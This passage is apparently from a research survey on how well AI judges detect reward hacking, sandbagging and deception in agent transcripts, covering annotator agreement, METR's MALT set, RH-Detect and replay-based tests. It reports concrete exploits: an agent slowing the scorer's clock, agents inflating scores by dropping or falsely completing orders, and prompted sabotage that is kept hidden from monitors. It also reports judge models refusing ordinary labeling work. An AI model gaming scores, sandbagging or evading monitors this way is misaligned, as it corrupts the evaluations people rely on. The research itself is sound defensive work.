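Some definitions of reward hacking are much wider. Quan and colleagues used a judge prompt that counts sandbagging and flattering the evaluator as reward hacking, and has the judge estimate how likely the user would be to want the run flagged. If annotators use a narrower definition than the judge, some of the judge's measured errors are only differences in definition.

An agent can make a false statement without lying, even when it has the correct information. In one of Sun and colleagues' puzzles, an agent swapped the rows and columns of its own map and told its partner about walls where the map showed none. Nothing in the exchange suggests that it meant to mislead. Smith and colleagues therefore assess falsity and belief separately. They count a statement as false if the scenario's documents contradict it, and afterwards ask the agent whether it said anything it believed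 to be false. The answer is only weak evidence, since an agent that lied during the task may lie about it later.

Sandbagging is the hardest misbehavior to label from a single transcript, because it can look exactly like honest failure. Comparing runs gives better evidence. If an agent reliably solves a type of problem and fails it only when a high score would have bad consequences for the agent, inability is an unlikely explanation. Annotators who can't compare runs should have the option to answer "cannot tell".

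A label of intent generally requires evidence that the agent had the relevant fact, understood it and acted because of it. *ParanoiaEval*'s annotators record separately whether the agent ever encountered that fact, which is the easiest of the three to establish. To judge the other two, annotators can look for a plan in the chain of thought, efforts to conceal what happened, or repeated attempts after a first exploit fails.

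Ahn and colleagues' game logs make an agent's purpose unusually easy to identify. Each imposter's private log contains lines such as "I am faking the wiring mission at Admin to appear busy", and for some actions the software inserts the line automatically. Few ordinary transcripts include such a clear statement of the agent's purpose.

Even when the reasoning is available, readers can disagree about what it shows. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), a person who could not see the judges' answers read the reasoning in 150 confirmed hacks and labeled it deceptive in 24% of them. GPT-5.5 agreed with this person on 87.3% of the cases (kappa 0.70), but it labeled the reasoning deceptive in 35.4% of the full set of 491 hacks. The 11.4-point gap between the two rates is nearly as large as the 12.7% of cases on which they disagreed, so GPT-5.5 probably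 gave the "deceptive" label in almost all of the disputed cases. An evaluator who used GPT-5.5's labels to estimate how common deception is would get a figure about 50% higher than the person's.

### Agreement between people

The next table compares agreement among people with agreement between people and a judge. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examines how chatbots respond when a user disputes an answer. One expert labeled 320 responses, and a second independently labeled 100 of them. For Sun and colleagues, the table gives agreement among people as Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters. The judge's figure is its agreement with the experts' majority.

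| Study | What people labeled | Kappa among people | Kappa between judge and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Persuasion, threats, refusals and concessions | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Sun and colleagues | Whether agents made up values | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Sun and colleagues | Whether agents combined their information | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Ahn and colleagues | 23 types of deceptive act | 0.79 | 0.71 |
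| Alnasser and colleagues | Whether the chatbot kept, softened, dropped or replaced its claim | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Alnasser and colleagues | Whether the chatbot apologized | 0.91 | 0.94 |

People agree most about things they can point to in the text, such as an apology. They agree less about matters of degree, such as how far a chatbot can soften a claim before it has dropped it. Misbehavior labels usually involve matters of degree, because they concern how the agent worked as well as what it produced. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that an AI judge's agreement with people was consistently lower on the agent's process than on its outcome.

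The figures are not directly comparable because the samples and the annotators differ. Ahn and colleagues' 0.79 measures agreement between the two developers who wrote the categories, and the second developer labeled only ten matches. Both had used those logs to build the categories, so other people labeling new logs would probably agree less. Smith and colleagues' 0.27 comes from 53 transcripts that two members of the public each rated.

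Low agreement can come from careless reading or from an unclear codebook, and only rereading the disputed cases can show which. Smith and colleagues reread 48 cases in which annotators had rejected the model's label. In 12 of them the model had broken its own rules, for example by recording a refusal when an agent had only turned down a request from the other agent. Almost all the other disagreements came from ambiguous definitions. When asked whether an agent had offered to change its proposal, the model counted offers made at any point in the conversation, while annotators stopped counting once the other agent had rejected the proposal. A clearer question might have resolved this disagreement in a way that adding annotators would not.

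A judge's agreement with people is hard to interpret if nobody has measured how well people agree with each other. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a model to label nearly a million agent steps by type of behavior, and checked its labels against one person's on 56 steps. The kappa was 0.30. The person found memory-related behavior in 13 of the steps and the model found it in none. Without a second person's labels, readers can't tell whether the model applied the categories badly or the categories are too vague for anyone to apply consistently.

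Similar kappas can also come from different errors. On the four-way question about claims, the judge tested by Alnasser and colleagues had a kappa of 0.52, close to the 0.54 between the two experts. Alnasser and colleagues suggest that the judge struggled because the distinctions are difficult for anyone. That doesn't fully explain its errors, because it matched the experts on only 44.9% of the responses where both had chosen the same label. When the four categories were merged into two, whether the chatbot kept its claim or gave it up, the match rose to 85.2%, so the judge is usable for this simpler question.

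### Why a judge can agree with the majority more than people agree with each other

On made-up values, Sun and colleagues' judge had a kappa of 0.707 with the experts' majority label, while the experts had a kappa of only 0.398 with each other. This is partly because a majority makes fewer random errors than one person. Suppose half the transcripts show misbehavior, and three people and a judge each independently misread 20% of the transcripts. Any two people agree on 68% of the transcripts (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), which is a kappa of 0.36. The majority is wrong on only about 10%, because that requires at least two people to misread the same transcript. The judge agrees with the majority on 74%, a kappa of 0.48, although it is only as accurate as each person.

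This effect is too small to account for the whole gap. By the same arithmetic, a judge no more accurate than one of Sun and colleagues' experts would have a kappa of about 0.52 with the experts' majority label. Sun and colleagues point to differences in how strictly the experts judged long transcripts. Four experts might rank the conversations in much the same order, from well grounded to largely made up, but use different cutoffs. The majority's cutoff then falls in the middle, and a judge with a similar cutoff will agree with the majority more often than a strict expert agrees with a lenient one. Similarly, the model judges in *Incident-Arena* agreed more about which runs were more suspicious than about which category each run belonged in.

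The judge may be more accurate than a typical expert, but kappa cannot distinguish this from two other possibilities. The middle line may be the wrong one, or the judge and several experts may have made the same mistake, such as believing an agent's confident but false summary. In the second case, the majority label contains the mistake, and repeating it raises the judge's kappa.

Random error can explain Smith and colleagues' result, but voting cannot, because they compared the model with individual annotators. If half of the correct answers are "yes", two people who each err independently on 24% of the questions will have a kappa of 0.27. A model that errs on 7% will have a kappa of 0.45 with each of them. This explanation implies that the model is more accurate than the annotators, but it assumes independent errors, and the rereading found systematic ones. Annotators confirmed only 43%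 of the refusals that the model had recorded.

### Runs with more than one defensible label

The calculations so far assume that every transcript has one correct label. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that many items have no single correct label, because the criteria are ambiguous or because people disagree on principle. The final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, calls this rating indeterminacy. The hard-coded answer in a task that did not forbid it is an example, since a careful reader could defend either label.

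Guerdan and colleagues separate three reasons why ratings vary. People may interpret the task differently, they may lose concentration, or they may find more than one answer reasonable and have to pick one. Leaving aside lapses of concentration, the share of people who answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question is:

share answering yes = share who accept only yes + c × share who accept both

Here c is the chance that a reviewer who accepts both answers picks "yes". Suppose 40% of reviewers call a run cheating. Reviewers may be deeply divided, with 40% sure it is cheating and 60% sure it is not. Or 80% may find both answers reasonable, with half of them picking "yes" (c = 0.5), while the other 20% are sure it is not cheating. The yes-or-no labels are identical in both cases, so a majority vote marks a judge that answers "yes" as wrong even in the second case, where most reviewers would accept that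 answer.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking reviewers to select every answer they consider reasonable. Adding a "maybe" option works equally well if reviewers must use it whenever both answers are defensible. The evaluator then makes a policy decision about what share of reviewers must find "yes" reasonable before a run counts as positive. A company might set the share low when looking for runs to investigate and high when deciding whether to void a score.

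The form of the question can change which judge looks best. When Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of toxic online comments, the judge selected by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one selected by their own. Nobody has shown that the loss would be as large for agent transcripts, but those transcripts clearly contain the ambiguity that causes it.

### How wrong labels distort a judge's score

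Some human labels are wrong. *The Art of Building Verifiers* reexamines labels from AgentRewardBench, a benchmark in which people judged whether web agents completed their tasks. An expert reviewed 30 runs labeled as successes and found that 8 were failures. In one, the agent had to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose a phone screenshot. Because the expert reviewed only 30 runs, the true share of labeled successes that were failures could be anywhere from 14% to 44%. These labels concern success, which is usually easier to judge than intent.

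Even a much lower error rate matters when misbehavior is rare. Let s be the share of misbehaving runs that people label correctly and f the share of benign runs that they wrongly label as misbehavior. If the judge's errors are independent of theirs, then with R, F and b as before:

measured recall = (b × s × R + (1 − b) × f × F) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 runs involve misbehavior, and that people recognize 90% of the misbehavior and mislabel only 1% of the benign runs. They label 189 runs as misbehavior, 90 correctly and 99 incorrectly. A perfect judge flags the 100 real cases, which include only 90 of the 189, so its measured recall is 48%. The judge from the earlier examples, with a true recall of 87% and a false positive rate of 5%, has a measured recall of 44%. The labeling errors make both judges' recall look much lower than it is and shrink the gap between them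 from 13 percentage points to about 4.

In samples enriched with misbehaving runs, labeling errors distort the judge's measured false positive rate more than its recall. With 100 misbehaving and 100 benign runs and the same labeling errors, the perfect judge has a measured recall of 99% but a measured false positive rate of 9%, because the ten misbehaving runs that people missed count as false alarms.

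By contrast, errors that the judge shares with the human labelers inflate its score. If a judge flagged exactly the 189 runs that people labeled as misbehavior, it would get a perfect score even though more than half of its flags would be wrong. METR's MALT labels have an error rate of about 6%, so scores measured against them could be too high or too low.

### Whether people can judge long technical transcripts

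One could object that people are too weak a standard for this work. Smith and colleagues told their annotators that they did not need to be experts or follow the technical details, and each conversation took 10 to 40 minutes to label. Some agent transcripts run to millions of tokens, and the evidence may be scattered across them. In one *BAITBENCH* task, two judges agreed on 41 cases of reward hacking, none of which was directly visible in the code, so a person who read only the final program would have missed them all. The steps the judges cited as evidence typically spanned about half of the run. If a model reads such transcripts better than people do, the human labels may be wrong where the two disagree.

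The objection applies strongly to hurried readers, but evaluators can give people more time and better tools. For *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judges of computer-using agents, six computer science graduate students first tried out the applications. They then replayed each run step by step on a purpose-built platform and wrote down their reasons. Three of them labeled each run, and experienced researchers settled disagreements. The work took about 800 hours. When *ParanoiaEval*'s experts disagree, they return to an answer card for the task. Similarly, CAISI's judges became more reliable once they had the intended solution. For *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), reviewers needed at least two years of industry experience. They also rated how much time and knowledge it took to spot each hack. Evaluators can use such ratings to check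 whether human labels become less reliable on difficult cases.

Experts also disagree, however. Sun and colleagues' four expert annotators had a detailed codebook but reached agreement of only 0.398 on made-up values. Adjudication turns such disagreements into a single label and corrects many oversights, but the error rate of the final labels remains unknown. Two people discussing a label may settle on the more confident one's mistake. An evaluator can estimate how stable the final labels are by having a second group repeat the whole process on a sample of runs.

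Evaluators can also use the judge to find mistakes in the labels by having an expert reread the runs where the judge and the annotators disagree. But if the expert rereads only those runs, measured agreement can only go up, because every correction turns a disagreement into an agreement. Mistakes that the judge and the annotators share stay in the labels. To find those, the expert also has to reread a random sample of the runs where the judge and the annotators agree.

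## Judges tested on hand-labelled transcripts

METR built MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts) to test judges against human labels and released it in October 2025. METR had begun using judges in its evaluations of new models but had no labeled runs to test them on. Two studies from 2026 reuse MALT's transcripts, so its strengths and gaps affect much of the evidence on how well judges match human labels.

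### How METR built MALT

MALT contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks.

| Group | Transcripts | Reviewed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Natural runs with misbehavior or other notable behavior | 171 | All |
| Runs in which METR prompted the misbehavior | 1,505 | All |
| Benign runs | 1,014 | All |
| Presumed benign runs | 8,229 | None |

To find natural misbehavior, METR searched runs it already had. It looked for unusual scores and for words such as "cheating", "exploit" and "hack", and used models to classify transcripts. People reviewed every suspected hack before it went into the set. The search produced 103 examples of reward hacking from 98 runs. In each example, the agent bypassed the task's constraints or ignored its instructions, and five runs carry both labels. In one run, the agent was asked to speed up a script that trains a model, but it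 skipped the training and submitted the original model as the result.

The search found 32 runs in which agents gave up with ample resources left, but no natural examples of the more severe kinds of sandbagging. METR therefore produced examples by prompting Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage the task, refuse it, solve only part of it, imitate a weaker model, or reason about whether to do well. It also instructed the model not to get caught through its code or output. METR chose Claude 3.7 Sonnet because its raw reasoning was available and because it followed such instructions more consistently than DeepSeek and Qwen models did. Prompting models to hack rewards did not work well, so MALT's reward hacks are all natural.

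In the prompted runs, the model often mentioned its instructions in its reasoning, so METR had Claude Sonnet 4 edit these mentions out. In one transcript, "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task". METR put the reasoning from all runs through the same process so that the editing would not reveal which runs were prompted. Staff checked 100 runs and found no incorrect edits, which makes an error rate above about 3% unlikely. But the edits removed only the mentions of instructions and left plain statements of intent, which are easy evidence for any judge that can read the reasoning. METR warns that the prompted examples are often obvious.

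METR's estimated 6% labeling error applies only to the unreviewed runs. METR left those runs out of its tests, so these errors do not affect its results.

A bigger problem for the results is that the reviewed misbehaving and benign runs come from different mixes of agents. By METR's counts, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 988 of the 1,014 reviewed benign runs, so a false positive rate measured on this set almost entirely reflects those two models. OpenAI's o3 produced 44 of the 98 reward-hacking runs but only one of the benign ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced all the prompted sandbagging and none of the reviewed benign runs. A judge that tends to give o3 higher scores regardless of its behavior will have a higher AUROC for reward hacking without recognizing any more cheating. METR found no difference in sandbagging detection when it told the judge which model it was reading. That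 makes bias against a named model less likely, but the judge could still react to differences in how the models write.

### What METR found

The best judge was GPT-5, with an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. At a false positive rate of 5%, METR's best judges had a recall of 0.87 for reward hacking and 0.78 for sandbagging. Because there were so few runs, the true recall for reward hacking could be anywhere from about 0.79 to 0.92.

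METR gave every judge the same unrefined prompt. It suspects that this is why Claude models did rather poorly as judges, so its ranking may partly reflect how well the prompt suited each model. GPT-5 ran without its extended reasoning, which may have worsened its results.

The main test was also easier than ordinary use because it left out other kinds of misbehavior. METR tested for reward hacking using only reward hacks and entirely benign runs, and for sandbagging using only sandbagged and entirely benign runs. When it added runs with other kinds of misbehavior, the judges raised more false alarms, because they often mistook sandbagging for reward hacking and vice versa. This matters little to an evaluator who wants to read every suspicious run, but more to one who voids scores automatically, since sandbagging does not inflate an agent's score.

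METR then hid the agent's reasoning from the judge. The judge detected reward hacking about as well as before, presumably because an exploit has to appear in the agent's code or commands to have any effect. It got worse at detecting sandbagging, because an agent that decides to fail may leave no trace of the decision outside its reasoning. It is unclear how much worse, because METR's summary calls access to the reasoning "key" for sandbagging, while its detailed discussion mentions a "slight dip". The reward hacking result is also uncertain, because only 45 of the 98 hacking runs had any reasoning to hide.

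Agents' reasoning may become harder to read in future, so METR also tested judges on altered versions of it. A model rewrote the reasoning to be shorter, vaguer, split between languages, or padded with irrelevant musings. None of these changes affected the judges' performance much. However, the rewriting prompts told the model to keep any discussion of sabotage, so the judges could still see the most important evidence.

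Some of the misses were basic. In one run, an agent asked to make a GPU program faster instead replaced the scorer's clock function with one that ran a thousand times too slowly, so a second of work would look like a millisecond. The code included a comment that the trick would "shrink the notion of time seen by the scorer". OpenAI's o4-mini gave the run the lowest suspicion score, 0. Its stated reason, that the agent had made valid optimizations without "mocking timers", was false. The prompt had listed this type of tampering as an example of cheating, so neither a subtle exploit nor a vague definition can explain the error.

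Similarly, in METR's evaluation of GPT-5, the number of hacks the judges caught was consistent with the recall measured on MALT, but they missed a few obvious hacks that staff found in other ways. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the missed 13% are all borderline or ingenious cases.

### The 2026 rerun

A year later, Hall and Thompson repeated the test with GPT-5, GPT-5 nano and three newer judges: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They kept their prompt as close as possible to METR's. At a false positive rate of 5%, the strongest judges caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging.

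| | Recall for reward hacking | Recall for sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 2025 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Hall and Thompson, 2026 | nearly all | around 0.80 |

Reward-hacking detection improved greatly, but newer models may not be the reason. According to OpenTools' news report on the study, *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, GPT-5 was among the judges that caught nearly all the reward hacking. If so, something other than the model changed between the two tests. Extended reasoning, which METR had left off, may explain the improvement. The selection of transcripts may also have differed, because METR published only 7,179 of them and keeps the rest private to prevent models from training on them. The newer judges could also have seen the published transcripts and their labels during training, although that would not explain a gain by GPT-5.

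Sandbagging detection barely changed, perhaps partly because of what the label covers. In 268 of the 1,505 prompted runs, METR labeled the agent only for reasoning about the task, for example about whether it was an evaluation. In one example, the agent concludes that the task is probably for training and decides to do it properly. METR's prompt asks the judge to flag such reasoning, but the run contains no underperformance. A better judge might still leave many of these runs unflagged, and some readers would agree with it.

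Hall and Thompson found that the judges missed some trickier hacks as well as sandbagging, though every judge recognized the plainest hacks, such as o3's fake scoring function in the Rust task. They also tested the judges on a second dataset, of risky things that agents did for real users. They report a persistent trade-off, in which catching more of the real cases means sifting through more false alarms.

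The burden also depends on the number of runs. Hall and Thompson consider a time when agents work throughout the economy. At a false positive rate of 5%, a company with a million benign runs a day would get 50,000 false alarms a day, regardless of the judge's recall.

Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label any of the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept theirs so that their results would stay comparable with METR's. In another test of models as log reviewers, described in *how good are slop vestigators*, Fable 5.1 likewise refused every request. Opus 5 switched to the older Opus 4.8 partway through two of its three 30-minute runs and all three of its two-hour runs.

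Refusals by the judge complicate validation. If the evaluator's software treats a missing verdict as a pass, every refusal on a misbehaving run counts as a miss. If a refusal causes a weaker model to take over partway through, error rates measured for the stronger model no longer apply. Evaluators need to count refusals separately and record which model produced each verdict.

### RH-Detect

A single labeled set shows only how a judge does on one kind of transcript. Quan and colleagues assembled RH-Detect from eleven public datasets, so the same judge can be tested on several kinds. The best pooled AUROC on RH-Detect, 0.962 for Qwen 3.5 Flash, is almost the same as GPT-5's on MALT. But most of the responses behind this figure are not agent runs, and people did not label them.

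Two of the six datasets supply nearly three quarters of the responses. Both consist of short tasks with an obvious way to game the score. In one task, for example, part of the score for a recommendation letter depends on how many positive words it contains, and the hack is to fill it with superlatives. GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 wrote these responses on request. A model checked the labels in one of the two datasets, and nobody checked them in the other. People verified the labels only in MALT and in TRACE, a set of coding-agent runs with simulated tools. Together, MALT and TRACE supply 936 of the 5,021 responses.

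These are also the two datasets in which an agent works over many steps with tools, and the four strongest judges did much worse on them. The table leaves out a sixth judge, Grok 4.1 Fast, which became unavailable before Quan and colleagues could test it on MALT.

| Judge | Accuracy on the other four datasets | Accuracy on MALT and TRACE | Difference (points) | AUROC on the other four | AUROC on MALT and TRACE |
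|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 96.1% | 80.2% | −15.9 | 0.978 | 0.878 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.9% | 82.5% | −13.4 | 0.978 | 0.902 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91.9% | 81.2% | −10.7 | 0.958 | 0.847 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 88.3% | 76.2% | −12.1 | 0.913 | 0.791 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 73.6% | 83.0% | +9.4 | 0.805 | 0.871 |

The four strongest judges had recall 24.7 to 28.4 points lower on MALT and TRACE than on the short tasks. Their balanced accuracy fell only about half as much, so most of the extra errors were misses rather than false alarms. A judge chosen for its low false positive rate on the short tasks would miss a lot of agent misbehavior.

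GPT-5 Nano was the weakest judge overall but had the highest accuracy of the five on the tool-use runs. It tended to give high suspicion scores, which probably helped there because the other judges scored those runs too low. Anyone choosing a judge for agent transcripts by pooled performance would have ruled it out.

Quan and colleagues do not attribute the drop to tool use itself. MALT and TRACE also differ from the other datasets in length, format, type of misbehavior and labeling method, and the comparison cannot separate these factors.

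Their other results suggest that most of the drop comes from TRACE. They report accuracy by type of misbehavior, and all 407 responses in their "deception" category come from MALT. Qwen 3.5 Flash classified 90.9% of these correctly. Its overall accuracy on the two datasets was 80.2%, so it must have classified only about 72% of the remaining 529 responses correctly, and all but 12 of those are from TRACE. The corresponding figures for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite are 92% and about 75%. A much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, had an AUROC of 0.881 on MALT and 0.716 on TRACE.

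The same counts show that the test contains little natural reward hacking. MALT contributes 419 runs, of which about 193 count as hacking. All but 12 of the 419 are in the deception category, where Quan and colleagues put METR's sabotage runs, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced on instruction. At most 12 runs can therefore be natural hacks, and RH-Detect's results on MALT are mainly about prompted sabotage, which METR itself classes with sandbagging.

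Quan and colleagues left out every transcript of more than 32,000 tokens, which made the test easier still. This reduced MALT from 572 runs to 419, removing about a third of the hacking runs but only a fifth of the benign ones. No TRACE transcripts were removed. These accuracies therefore come from runs far shorter than many of those in the Hugging Face investigation.

#### Changing the input or training the judge

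Quan and colleagues also tried giving judges less to read. Removing the agent's reasoning raised the AUROC of Qwen3.5-4B from 0.779 to 0.849, lowered that of Qwen 3.5 Flash from 0.977 to 0.950, and made no difference to GPT-5 Nano. The reasoning may have distracted or persuaded the small model but given the larger one useful evidence. In another version, a model first copied out the most suspicious passages and the judge read only those. Qwen 3.5 Flash did nearly as well as with the full transcript when it picked the passages itself (0.958), but much worse when GPT-5 Nano picked them (0.879). A validation result therefore applies to the whole system tested, including any model that prepares the transcript, and may not hold if one part is replaced.

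A judge trained on labeled examples can perform worse on datasets it wasn't trained on. Quan and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B to answer yes or no. On new examples from the datasets it had trained on, its AUROC was 0.997. They then repeated the training six times, each time leaving out a different dataset and testing only on that one. The average AUROC across these tests was 0.895, compared with 0.859 for the untrained model. Training improved AUROC on five of the six datasets, including MALT, where it rose from 0.881 to 0.937. On School of Reward Hacks, one of the two collections of short tasks, it fell from 0.869 to 0.729.

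The gap between 0.997 and 0.895 shows how much the features of a particular dataset, such as its task templates or formatting, can raise a judge's score. A developer who sets aside a random tenth of a labeled set for testing would see only the higher figure. Setting aside a whole source gives a better estimate of how a trained judge will do on unfamiliar agents.

### Checks on a few hundred runs or fewer

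Few studies test their judge this thoroughly. Most are about the agents and report a small comparison with human labels, often in an appendix, to show that the judge can be trusted.

*SWE-Misbehavior* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often coding agents go beyond their tasks, for example by editing unrelated files. Software can detect most of these violations by comparing files before and after the run, but four of the eleven measures need a judge to read the log. Three annotators with experience in AI research labeled 200 runs for each of these four measures, and the majority decided each label. Of the three judges tested, Gemini 3 Flash agreed most closely with the annotators.

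| What the judge had to detect | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The agent skipped required files or read others | 96.5% | 0.85 |
| The agent did not do the requested task | 72.0% | 0.37 |
| The agent made unnecessary changes to the computing environment | 92.5% | −0.01 |
| The agent wasted computing resources | 93.5% | −0.02 |

The judge did best at matching the files an agent opened against a list, a task that needs little interpretation. Its raw agreement was lowest on whether the agent had done what the user asked. Do and colleagues attribute this to the need to follow every action through a long log and work out the combined result. Judging reward hacking requires much the same work, because the judge must decide whether the agent's steps together accomplish the intended task.

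On the last two measures, raw agreement is high but kappa is slightly below zero. Do and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of violations, which is known to depress kappa. But the figures suggest a more serious problem. On changes to the environment, the judge and the annotators disagreed about 15 of the 200 runs. If both statistics describe the same 200 runs, a kappa of −0.01 is possible only if the judge and the annotators never flagged the same run, and one side flagged 1 run while the other flagged 14. The judge probably flagged the 14, because it flagged about 6% of runs in the main experiment. In that case, the annotators rejected all 14 of its flags.

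The figures for wasted resources also imply that the judge and the annotators never flagged the same run, so the sample gives no evidence that the judge can recognize either violation. Yet the main results rely on its verdicts, including the finding that one combination of agent and model made unnecessary changes to the environment in 53% of runs on one group of tasks. That rate might be right, since violations may be easier to recognize where they are common, but this check cannot support it. A useful check would have added runs the judge had flagged, to give the annotators more possible violations to assess.

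Some samples are far smaller. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a study of agents that change themselves by learning from their own work, includes an experiment with 25 test cases. In each, an agent first did a harmless task, such as extracting files from an archive, and could save the tool it wrote. It then got a similar task in which a flaw in that tool could do damage. For example, the new archive might be built to write files outside the intended folder. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the agent acted unsafely, and the rates of unsafe behavior for eight models ranged from 56% to 76%.

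With 25 cases, each verdict moves an agent's rate by four percentage points, so the highest and lowest rates are five cases apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was judging its own runs, had the lowest rate, but it was only one case below the next two models. Comparing a judge with human labels on 25 cases would be just as imprecise. If the measured kappa were 0.8, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.55 to nearly 1. Even perfect agreement would be consistent with an error rate as high as 11%. In a different experiment, with 40 cases about what agents learn from memory, Shao and colleagues had both a model and a person judge the responses. Adding a human judge is practical with so few cases, and it makes the result much less dependent on the model judge.

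A small hand-labelled sample can be enough to check a judge when the measured effect is large. If a judge labels agents' behavior unsafe in about two thirds of cases, moderate errors will not change the conclusion that the problem is common.

### Misbehavior that nobody labeled

Hand-labelled transcripts are good for showing that a judge is bad. o4-mini gave a score of 0 to the agent that slowed the clock, which was wrong regardless of any gaps in MALT, because the agent had plainly cheated. Reviewed benign runs also show which kinds of honest work trigger false alarms. High recall is harder to interpret because it is measured only on misbehavior that somebody found.

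METR's search for reward hacks probably favored conspicuous ones. A run would be left out of the 98 if its exploit raised the agent's score by a believable amount, its transcript contained none of the search words, and the models that classified transcripts did not recognize the exploit. Missing such a run would not count against a judge.

METR's own estimate suggests that many cases are missing. If 6% of the 8,229 presumed benign runs have the wrong label, about 490 of them contain some behavior that METR would have labeled, almost three times the 171 natural examples in the set. The estimate is rough because it comes from the reviewed runs, where nearly all the benign examples are from two Claude models, while most of the unreviewed runs are from older models. Many of the missing cases may also be minor, such as an agent giving up early. Still, fairly little work would improve the set.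 At that rate, people reviewing a random 500 of these runs would find about 30 cases that no search had selected, and a judge's recall on those would be more informative than its recall on the conspicuous ones.

Random review would not catch misbehavior that a careful reader cannot see. For this reason, METR advises against relying on transcript judges to catch sandbagging. It considers good performance on MALT neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks. The recall of 0.78 was measured almost entirely on a model that sandbagged because it was told to and often wrote down its plan. Recall could be much lower for an agent that sandbags for its own reasons and keeps them out of the transcript.

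## Judges tested where the truth is known by construction

Hand labels omit misbehavior that no reader noticed, and readers often disagree about intent. Researchers can avoid both problems by building tests whose answer is known before anyone reads the transcript. For example, they can design a task in which software determines how the agent earned its score, or insert a hack at a known place in an honest run. They then know one specific fact for certain, such as that a command tampered with the scorer or that a database record changed. That fact is usually narrower than the misbehavior a judge is supposed to detect, and the runs are often less natural than ordinary agent work.

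### Undoing the suspected cheat

An agent's score can exceed its real progress because the agent cheated or made mistakes without noticing. A judge has to tell these apart, and honest failures are far more common than cheating. *Hacking or Just Failing?* points out that SpecBench, a benchmark for coding agents, counts the whole difference between an agent's results on visible and hidden tests as reward hacking, even though its developers found that most of the difference comes from unintended failures.

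The task in *Hacking or Just Failing?* makes it possible to tell cheating from failing. The agent must match orders with delivery records, write down how much arrived and cite the evidence. Its visible score is the share of orders in its report that are marked complete. The tools let the agent cheat in two ways. It can drop an unfinished order from the report, or mark an order complete without doing the work. Afterwards, software replays the agent's actions, undoes the suspected cheat in the final state and computes the score again. If the score falls, the cheat had inflated it.

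Three scripted runs with six orders each show why this is necessary. Before the repair, all three runs have the same scores and the same real progress.

| What the agent did | Visible score | Real progress | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked on all six orders but made errors in three | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Finished three orders and marked all six complete | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Finished three orders and removed the other three | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

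The final reports could mislead a judge, because the honest agent's report overstates its accuracy while everything in the third agent's report is literally true.

The main test used 60 runs by a small agent, Llama 3.1 8B, with no instruction to cheat. The agent tried one of the two cheats in 14 runs and failed honestly in 35. The judges used either the narrow definition of manipulation (only those two actions) or the wide one (anything that raises the score without real progress). The AUROC column shows how well the judges separated those 14 runs from the 29 honest failures whose scores were too high.

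| Judge | Exploits caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, wide definition | 4 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, narrow definition | 13 | 20 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, wide definition | 9 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Two simple rules | 14 | 1 | 0.98 |

Changing the small judge's prompt mostly traded misses for false alarms, while the stronger judge did better on the same input. But with so few exploits, Gemini's true recall could be from 39% to 84%, and its AUROC from 0.66 to 0.93. The rules' near-perfect result is less impressive because they check the same two conditions that define an exploit in the labels.

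The small judge seems to have been prone to flagging ordinary work in general, and its false alarms had little to do with inflated scores. In a larger set of runs by another small agent, the judge flagged 48% of honest failures and 35% of honest successes under the narrow definition. Nearly all of those failures had scores below the agent's real progress, because the agent had done work without marking it complete.

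The most informative test involved an exploit that no prompt mentioned. An agent that has finished two of four required orders has a score of 0.5. If it adds two orders that nobody asked for and completes them, its score rises to 0.67. Gemini flagged none of the 5 scripted runs of this exploit in the first batch and none of the 25 in the second. It usually noticed the extra orders, mentioning them in 82 of its 100 explanations for the second batch. But it treated the runs as incomplete work, even when its prompt contained the wide definition, which plainly covers them. A wider definition does not help if the judge fails to work out how an action affects the score.

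Llama 3.1 8B, given the log of actions and the narrow definition, flagged all 25 of the later runs and none of 25 similar honest failures. But every one of its explanations incorrectly stated that the agent had removed required orders. The judge gets a perfect score if only its flags are counted, but a reviewer who checked its stated reason would probably dismiss the flag. All the runs follow one script, so they are not independent.

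Replay can show that an agent took an action and that the action raised its score, but not that the agent meant to cheat. In a separate check of its ability, the agent in the main test completed only 2 of 10 tasks honestly, so some of its "exploits" may have been confusion.

### Planting a hack in a transcript

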